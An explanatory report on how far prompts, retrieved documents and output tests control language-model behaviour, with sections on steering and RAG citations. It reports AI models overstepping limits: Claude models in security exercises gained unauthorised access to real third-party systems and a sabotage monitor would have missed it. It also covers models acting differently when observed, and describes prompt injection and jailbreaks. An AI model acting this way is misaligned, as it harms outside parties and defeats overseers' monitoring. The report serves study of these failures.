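# Limits of prompt engineering, retrieval and output evaluation as levers on AI system behaviour

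## What do prompts, retrieval and output tests change, and what do they leave unseen?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, an instruction or half a document, it produces words that could follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do many of the systems that companies use to answer customers, handle paperwork or write code. Most of these companies take a model that a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has already trained and steer it from outside. They write its instructions (prompt engineering). They use software to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt, the text the model receives as input, before it answers (retrieval). They also grade its outputs on a set of test inputs (output evaluation).

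*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) documented how common this is, using interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the makers of 86 working or pilot "agents", models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a model exactly as its developer supplied it. In the survey, 79% of systems ran on prompts written by hand, often with a language model's help, and 74% relied on people to check the outputs. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages are a rough guide to the industry.

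Prompts, retrieval and output tests don't show how the model reached its output. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what happens between the prompt and the answer.

### How a model produces its output

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses weights, also called parameters, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the prompt. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the prompt. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds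 it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

An algorithm sets a language model's weights during training. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start with random weights and give the model an enormous amount of text, training it to predict the next word. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, repeating this trillions of times. Developers then usually train the model further to make its answers useful. Anyone with the finished model can read every weight and record every activation, but the numbers are hard to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to a human reader as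 raw lists of numbers.

A single expression captures what determines the output:

p(y | instructions, documents, request; weights)

This is the probability that the model produces the output y, given the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's request, when the model has these particular weights. The vertical bar means "given". The semicolon separates what the model receives each time from what training has already settled. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, use a more compact version in which one letter, C, stands for everything in the prompt. They break the probability of a whole output into a product over its tokens:

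p(y | C; weights) = p(y₁ | C; weights) × p(y₂ | y₁, C; weights) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, C; weights)

Here y₁ is the first token of the output and y_T the last. Suppose an answer consists of two tokens, "Recommend" and "payment", and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.8 after the first. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 is the probability that the model writes something else, and a person who reads only this answer does not see those alternatives.

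### What each method changes

Prompt engineering and retrieval change the model's input, which is the terms between the bar and the semicolon. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of these techniques, sorts the information available to a model by whether it is in the weights, in the prompt the user or operator wrote, or in retrieved text that software inserts. A model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

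Changing the prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot. The activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so a different prompt sets off a different computation and may lead to a different decision. Mei and colleagues cite a case in which adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" raised a model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to its weights.

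Output evaluation draws samples of y and passes them to a grader, which may be a person, a program or a second model, and the grader returns a score. This changes nothing in the expression, and the score has an effect only if someone acts on it. An operator might rewrite the instructions, replace a document or take the task away from the model, all of which leave the weights unchanged. The operator might also change the weights by retraining the model or switching to another one. Mei and colleagues formalise the first kind of response as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the way of assembling the prompt that earns the highest expected grade over a range of tasks. The weights appear in their formula but stay fixed during the search.

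Operators mostly notice a model's weights when the developer replaces them. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their prompts and tests had become tied to the behaviour of one model, and that a newer model could break a working system. One team kept an old model running alongside the new one for this reason.

External (black-box) methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while internal (white-box) methods read or change its weights or activations.

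All three methods described so far work from outside the model. Internal methods come mainly from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Quanta Magazine compares the external approach to behavioural psychology and the internal one to neuroscience. Many operators cannot use internal methods. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed-source models, whose developers do not release the weights.

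### Two rules that pass the same test

Imagine an insurer that uses a language model to recommend whether to pay household claims. The prompt contains the company's instructions, the policy and supporting papers that retrieval has found, and the claim itself. Before launch, the insurer tests the assistant on 200 old claims for which it knows the right answer. (That is more than most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews did. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers.)

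The old claims came from two offices. The northern office asked customers for receipts and photographs before it forwarded anything, so all 120 of its claims include proof of the loss. The other 80 came from the southern office, where staff had turned them down because the customer never sent any proof. By accident, the test set therefore has proof in every claim with a northern postcode and in none with a southern one.

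Suppose two versions of the assistant both get all 200 cases right. One recommends payment when the file contains proof of the loss, and the other does so when the postcode is northern. Shortly after launch, a customer in the south claims for a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's report, dated photographs and an invoice.

| Claims | Proof of loss | Postcode | Documents rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
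| 120 test cases | Yes | North | Pay | Pay |
| 80 test cases | No | South | Refuse | Refuse |
| The burst pipe | Yes | South | Pay | Refuse |

The two assistants differ in their internal decision, meaning the part of the computation that causes one output rather than another. The term doesn't imply consciousness. In a real model, the two rules would appear as a difference in probabilities rather than as lines of code. On the burst pipe, one model might give "pay" a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.05, a difference that the insurer's test scores don't show.

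The insurer could have separated the two rules without looking inside the model, by changing only the postcode in one file and checking whether the recommendation changed. But someone would first have had to think of testing the postcode, and there are usually many factors that could matter. Even with two yes-or-no factors, the 200 cases cover only two of the four possible combinations, and four rules fit them perfectly: the two above, one that requires both proof and a northern postcode, and one that accepts either. With ten such factors there are 1,024 combinations. The 200 cases cover at most 200 of them, so the model could go either way on at least 824, and at least 2⁸²⁴ rules would pass the test. This count includes every logically possible rule. Training makes some far more likely than others, but the count doesn't show which.

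A wrong rule might also stay in use for some time. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learns about mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval.

### The case against relying on external methods

The insurance example illustrates a general argument, which runs as follows.

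1. **Inputs select among behaviours that the weights allow.** A prompt or a document can make an output more or less likely, but the weights settle how the model will respond to any prompt, including those that nobody has written yet. How much this takes out of an operator's hands depends on experiments that measure how reliably models follow instructions, and what they do when a document contradicts what they learned in training.
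2. **Tests see a finite sample.** The insurer saw 200 outputs and may go on to receive a million claims. How serious this is depends on the statistics of rare failures, on how closely the test inputs resemble the ones that arrive later, and on how often the grader is right.
3. **Different internal decisions can produce the same sample.** The two claims rules prove that this is possible. Whether it is a practical problem depends on how real models behave. One relevant body of evidence concerns models that recognise a test: according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Another concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer, since the premise would lose much of its force if that text reliably named the factors behind the decision.

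Good results from prompting, retrieval and output tests do not show which internal process produced them, so the model may still fail on inputs that were not tested.

People who make this argument usually also claim that internal methods can find what external ones miss. That claim does not follow from the three premises and needs its own evidence, chiefly from experiments in which some auditors can look inside a flawed model and others cannot. Which uses of AI call for that kind of scrutiny is a separate and disputed question.

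The most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares training a model to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions, but the resulting mechanisms are "emergent", and nobody can say precisely why a model chose one word over another. Amodei concludes that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. The essay applies this to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. There are a huge number of possible tricks, and the only way to discover that one works is to try it.

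Deception is the hardest case for external methods, because a deceptive model would produce reassuring outputs. In a footnote, Amodei compares testing for deception by talking to a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but isn't reliable. Amodei also conceded that, at the time, no one had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by models in truly real-world conditions, and attributed this to the models' opacity. This part of the argument is hard to assess from outside, because opacity would leave the evidence missing whether or not the danger was real.

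Amodei's remedy is a kind of brain scan for models. In his essay's example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas activated its internal representation of "Dallas", which triggered "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". A model that had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would have given the same answer. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found more than 30 million such representations, called features, in one mid-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

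Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability, makes a similar case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. According to the essay, OpenAI had tested the update before release and its expert testers had felt that something was off, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. So the external checks did produce a warning, and Goodfire complains that OpenAI had no tools to trace it to a cause.

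In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, puts the third premise in terms of training. McGrath calls current practice "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training and repeat. Unless they can write the program by hand, they have to accept "any learned algorithm that computes the given output on the given inputs". McGrath gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang. It gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate, because the two always appeared together in the data. The postcode in the insurance example is likewise learned through correlation, but it is harder to notice than pirate slang.

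Both advocates have money at stake. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and research, and its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which calls the black-box approach "an unnecessary handicap", announces a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview, gives the price of Goodfire's research platform as $1,000 a month per user for business customers and says its custom research projects can cost seven figures. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from the field. The two advocates are also not independent of each other, since The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described Goodfire in November 2026 as backed by Anthropic.

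Scale AI, which has a different product to sell, offers some support for this view. It builds evaluations, including a test of whether models lie under pressure, and accepts that deception is hard to rule out thoroughly from external behaviour alone. However, it cites Amodei for this point and offers no new evidence.

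## How far does a prompt control what a model does?

The case against external methods starts from the premise that a prompt can only select among behaviours that the weights allow. That limit would matter little to an operator if models nearly always followed their prompts. Researchers have tested how well prompts work by comparing them with activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations, and prompts have mostly worked better.

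### Prompts compared with activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations as it runs. In the simplest version, a developer who wants more enthusiastic answers takes three steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of texts, one enthusiastic and one flat, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract the flat average from the enthusiastic one. The resulting list of numbers is the steering vector, z.
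3. While the model answers a new request, add a multiple of z to the activations at that layer, for every token.

In symbols:

steered activation = original activation + α × z

The coefficient α sets how strongly the steering vector changes the activation. If an activation is (2, 1), the vector is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, the steered activation is (3, −1). Real activations contain thousands of numbers. The later layers then use the steered activation, while the weights and the prompt stay unchanged.

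Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested both approaches at three levels of detail. At the coarsest level, the target is what to express, such as enthusiasm. At the middle level, it is how to express it, for instance with celebratory emphasis, and at the finest, it is a piece of text that must appear, such as "hooray". The 72 targets covered personality, sentiment and features of language. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Another model graded every answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target, followed the original request and read. They combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one grade is low.

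On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average score was 0.81 with no intervention and 3.10 with an instruction in the prompt. The simple steering method described above scored 1.98. The best steering method, which learns its vector through training instead of subtracting averages, scored 2.56. The other two models produced the same ranking. But the gap depends heavily on the level of detail, as Gemma's scores for features of language show:

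| Level | Example of a target | Instruction in the prompt | Simple steering | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Be more repetitive | 2.72 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Middle | Restate each point in other words | 3.03 | 2.78 | 2.16 |
| Fine | Include "(i.e.," | 3.21 | 0.14 | 2.00 |

Both kinds of steering beat the instruction at the coarsest level here, though not on every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompts with three worked examples did best at every level. Simple steering probably fails at the finest level because it relies on an average over many texts, which captures a general tendency better than an exact string. A prompt can give the model the exact string to copy. Each test had one target and one reply, so the results don't show what happens with several instructions or in a long conversation.

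Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked into why steering lags behind. A prompt also changes activations, so they could measure its effect in the same units. They ran a model over the same answer twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They then built a steering method that varies the push:

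steered activation = original activation + α × λ × z

A small trained component computes λ from the original activation at each token, and λ can be zero. In the most faithful version, Heyman and Vandeputte trained λ and z to make the steered activations match those a prompt produces. For the persona tests, they used only answers on which the prompt had worked.

This version, applied at every layer, beat prompting at giving three models an evil, flattering or fabricating persona. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 83.9 out of 100 against 71.6 for prompting, with equally coherent answers, but on the two Llama models it led by only about one point. It did not consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions, such as a request to answer in two sections. Combining a prompt with steering worked better than a prompt alone. On Mistral-7B, one combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5% but made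 the answers somewhat less coherent.

Steering tends to have larger side effects than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and measured how each affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the score for expressing the target by 1.31 on a two-point scale, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it also reduced the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. When the researchers switched from English to four other languages, the intended effect mostly survived, but answers lost more relevance than in English for 11 of the 13 methods reported, including prompting.

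Results also vary with the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a steering vector can amplify a tendency but struggles to bring in biographical knowledge. Stronger steering helped only up to a point, after which the trait faded. Steered responses also averaged 44 for relevance, against about 80 for prompted ones. That average covers all their trials, probably including some where the steering was too strong, so careful tuning might reduce the loss of relevance.

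In one of their results, prompting did worse than steering, which raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, more than 60 points above what an instruction achieved. The weights evidently allowed a behaviour that the instruction didn't bring out, so a model's response to instructions is an incomplete guide to what it can do. These experiments also tested only how well each method controls behaviour, and a method that does this poorly may still be good at revealing the behaviour's cause.

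### Where instructions lose their hold

Small changes in a prompt's emphasis can change many of a model's judgments. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They tested the same pairs with a neutral prompt and with prompts that stressed support, contradiction or uncertainty. Depending on the model, between 24% and 57% of the pairs got different labels under different prompts. Mistral-7B recognised 19% of the contradictions with the neutral prompt, 45% when the prompt stressed contradiction and 1% when it stressed uncertainty.

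In a second experiment, the models checked factual claims. When the prompt stressed refuting evidence, Mistral caught 30% of false claims, up from 11%, but accepted 38% of true ones, down from 71%. An insurer that told its assistant to look hard for reasons to refuse claims might likewise catch more invalid claims but accept fewer valid ones.

These prompts differed in emphasis, so the model was partly following instructions. A cleaner test changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations in Llama-3.2-3B for several instructions that all asked for flattery. From the tenth layer onwards, the activations differed more between these instructions than between the new steering method and the prompt it imitated. This shows that equivalent prompts cause different computations, but not how often the answers changed.

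Models can fail to follow even simple formatting instructions. The four small models in Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests followed them between 62% and 86% of the time. Larger models do better, but operators' prompts tend to contain many instructions, so small failure rates add up. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time and the failures are independent, it will break at least one of 20 instructions in about 18% of its answers.

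Instructions can also conflict. The model's training then determines which one it follows, and which one it follows may change as the exchange goes on. Anthropic measured this in September 2026 while investigating a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems. It reran the model from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder competed with the original instruction to complete the task and with everything the model had written since.

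| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. An instruction that works in a single exchange may therefore not work in the middle of a long task, where agents do much of their work.

A prompt also has no secure boundary between instructions and other text. The operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's request reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. A sentence in a customer's invoice that reads like an instruction may therefore affect the output. Inserting such a sentence on purpose is called prompt injection.

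Heyman and Vandeputte cite this vulnerability as a drawback of prompting. A steering vector is not text, so a document can't override it with an instruction, although the document still affects the activations that the vector modifies. Documents can also influence a model without giving instructions, for instance by contradicting what it learned in training.

### What mathematics says about prompts

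Some limits don't depend on how well a particular model follows instructions. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several for "hard" prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens rather than numbers that a developer tunes directly. The proofs assume a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with fixed weights and the same prompt in front of every query. A prompt succeeds if the model gives the correct answers a high enough probability, measured by the average of −log p(correct answer) over the queries.

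Their first result is that deciding whether a successful prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, if the prompt's length can be at most a polynomial function of the answer's length. A proposed prompt is easy to check by running the model, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a search for a prompt, using a transformer built for the purpose. It shows that some searches are very hard, though in everyday use trial and error often finds a good prompt.

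The second group of results concerns length:

- **Short prompts.** If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, for instance as its square root, the average effect per token shrinks towards zero. The model reads its own earlier output along with the prompt, so the prompt makes up less and less of what it reads.
- **Very long prompts.** If the prompt is long enough compared with the query and answer, it drowns out the query. Two queries of the same length that end in the same token then get nearly the same answer.
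- **Proportional prompts.** If the prompt grows in proportion to the answer, neither problem is inevitable. The proof shows only that some transformers avoid them.

A counting argument shows why short prompts can't make every long answer likely. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 100,000 prompts of five tokens and 10²⁰ answers of 20 tokens. Each prompt can make only a limited number of answers likely, because the probabilities must add up to one, so no five-token prompt will make most of the answers likely. The limit is only a modest concern, since an operator rarely needs a model to be able to produce every possible string. The theorems about length also have constants that depend on the model, and they don't give the number of tokens at which the limit would start to matter in a commercial system.

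The third result is the most useful to someone who tests prompts. It limits the gap between a prompt's success rate on a random sample of test cases and its success rate on all cases from the same source:

gap ≤ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

Here L is the maximum prompt length, T is the vocabulary size, N is the number of test cases and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Yu and colleagues also proved that for some models and tasks the gap is large when there are too few test cases for the prompt's length. The number of test cases therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt.

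Suppose the prompt has up to 100 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000 and δ is 5%. Keeping the gap below ten percentage points then takes about 890,000 test cases. With the insurer's 200 claims, the formula gives a gap of more than 100 percentage points, so it provides no guarantee.

The number is so large because the guarantee covers every prompt of up to 100 tokens, including one chosen because it happened to suit the test cases. If the insurer had written its prompt before drawing 200 claims at random, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would put the measured success rate within about ten percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. An operator who keeps rewriting a prompt until it passes therefore needs fresh cases to test the final version.

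### When the prompt is false

A prompt can also do harm because the model accepts it. The Mythos 5 run was one of four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise against a fictional target, and the prompt said that it had no internet access. This was false, because a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to touch. The models went on to gain unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outside parties, in runs that lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5. In that case, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the model had internet access by design.)

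Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly recognised the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. For the rest, it either described the actions as part of the simulation or didn't address whether the systems were real.

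In July, Anthropic put nearly all the blame for the incidents on the prompt, describing them as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, with added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty set-up.

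The other incidents show that the false statement was only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. In this case a missing instruction mattered too. The researchers added permission to end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model then quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone offline. When they started from the later point at which it was debating whether the internet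 was real, it quit in 40% of reruns within ten turns. (Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.)

The false premise could also have caused the safeguards to fail. Anthropic tested a monitoring model that reads written reasoning and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

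Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with a tool that turns them into short written explanations. Of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had an explanation suggesting that the environment was real. This hints that the model's statements may not have matched its internal state, but Anthropic considers it weak evidence because the tool can produce false explanations. The company says that in practice it puts more trust in the written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions.

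In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about whether these results carry over to real systems. If they do, retraining reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it.

### Prompting as a way to study models

Anthropic learned much of what it knows about these incidents by changing a model's input text and observing how it responded. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that this kind of work deserves more respect. They distinguish prompt engineering, which looks for the wording that scores best on a task, from "prompt science", which varies prompts systematically to test a claim about the model. Testing whether "let's think step by step" improves accuracy is prompt science, because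 the result could prove the claim wrong. They point out that researchers discovered many important abilities of language models this way, including learning from examples in the prompt.

Prompts can also reveal something about how a model reaches its answers. Holtzman and Tan describe experiments with ciphers that replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The model coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. A model that had learned the general rule should have handled any shift, so this one had probably learned only the common cases. The experimenters could infer this without examining the model's activations.

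Holtzman and Tan argue that prompts are brittle because a model has to infer a lot from little context, and that this sensitivity to wording helps researchers find out which factors affect its behaviour. This is a good defence of prompting as a research method, but it is less reassuring for operators, and they concede that brittleness makes models harder to control. They also list designing prompts that stay effective against hostile inputs as a problem for future research. They consider internal methods complementary to prompting but think researchers have overrated them.

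The weakest part of their argument is the claim that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", meaning that a model doesn't behave differently because someone is watching. Anthropic's follow-up questions to Mythos 5 suggest otherwise. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning, and in 27% when the researchers told it its answer was a private note the operators would not read.

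## Does giving a model documents control its answers?

Retrieved documents reach a model through its prompt, so a prompt's limits apply to them too, but operators often expect more of documents than of instructions. A company that gives its assistant the current policy manual wants the manual to determine the answer, not what the model learned in training. In most tests the documents do determine most answers, but the other answers can look the same, including their citations.

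### How retrieval works and where it fails

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A typical system works in five steps:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It does the same with the user's question. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
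3. Software scores every passage against the question and ranks them.
4. It inserts the best few passages into the prompt, each with a number.
5. The model writes an answer and cites passages by number.

A common score for the third step is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and the bars stand for length. If the question is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Some systems rank passages by shared words instead, or combine the two approaches. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia into 100-token passages and used a word-matching formula to pick 30 for each question. A neural model then reordered the 30, and the top five went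 into the prompt.

Each step can fail, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. In the case of the insurer's claims assistant, they might look like this:

| Step | Possible failure | What a reader of the answer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The cut separates a payment limit from its exception | Nothing, without opening the full manual |
| Representing | A passage that merely sounds similar gets a vector close to the question's | A citation that is off the topic, if the reader follows it |
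| Ranking | The right passage comes sixth and only five go in | Sometimes an admission that the documents lack the answer, sometimes a confident wrong answer |
| Inserting | The passage comes from last year's manual | A genuine citation to an outdated page |
| Generating | The model misreads the passage | A mismatch, if the reader compares the two |
| Generating | The model ignores the passage and answers from memory | Nothing, if the passage happens to agree |

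In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and graded the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without documents. The best tool answered 65% of the questions accurately.

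When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, one legal research tool produced a real case called Luther v. Locke, probably because the names were similar. Another tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them. One vendor had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. These products date from the spring of 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

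### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

A supplied passage may contradict a model's parametric knowledge, the facts that training has stored in its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from two others. Retrieved passages can contradict each other, and a model's parametric knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question. This inconsistency is likely for facts that change over time, because the training text contains both old and new versions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures the inconsistency by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies.

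When a supplied passage conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied passage in 94% to 100% of cases, whether their trained knowledge of the fact was shaky or firm. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six models. In more than 60% of cases, an unrelated passage made the models disregard an answer they had given correctly without it. Retrieval therefore has a strong effect on answers, but not always the one the operator intends.

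Suppose the insurer's manual has raised its limit on water damage payments from 2,000 to 5,000, but the model learned the old figure in training. The system finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model uses it in 90% of those cases. The model therefore answers from the manual 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. For simplicity, this example assumes that it answers from memory the rest of the time.

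| What happened | Share of answers | Answer under the old manual | Answer under the new manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage found and used | 85.5% | 2,000 (right) | 5,000 (right) |
| Passage found but ignored | 9.5% | 2,000 (right) | 2,000 (wrong) |
| Passage not found | 5.0% | 2,000 (right) | 2,000 (wrong) |
| **Total right** | | **100%** | **85.5%** |

The assistant would have scored perfectly on a test under the old manual, and the insurer might have concluded that it always followed the manual. The 14.5% of answers that came from memory became visible only when the manual changed. Even now, a test covering the whole manual would miss most of them. If the assistant's memory still matches 80% of the rules, only 0.145 × 0.2 = 2.9% of its answers are wrong, and it scores 97.1%.

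Experiments have found the same masking. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated failures to find information from failures to use it by having a model judge whether the supplied text was enough to answer each question. The judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. When the text was not enough, leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Memory doesn't account for all of these correct answers, since some questions had yes-or-no answers that a model could guess, and in others the text filled one gap in what the model already knew. The models also gave wrong answers when the text was sufficient, and better retrieval alone would not have fixed those errors.

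Joren and colleagues also found that documents made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the extra answers were correct, but when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Telling a model to use only the documents works better with some models than others. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave eleven models this instruction along with five random, irrelevant passages. A model that followed the instruction would have answered no questions correctly. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, GPT-4o 2.9% and Llama-3-8B 0.3%. All of these models are now several generations old.

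### Citations that support an answer without causing it

Citations let a reader check whether a passage supports the answer, but not whether the model used the passage to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the answer, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal influence on the answer. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that confirms this. The model could have taken the fact from the document, or produced it from training and then found a document that agreed, and the reader would see the same answer and citation. They call the second case post-rationalisation.

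The difference matters little for Berlin, but it matters to the insurer because a citation to the manual suggests that the next answer will change when the manual does.

Wallat and colleagues tested how easily a model's citations could be shifted to a different passage. They took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, added them to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but the original answer hadn't cited it. The researchers counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

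That experiment covered one model and had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control and used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

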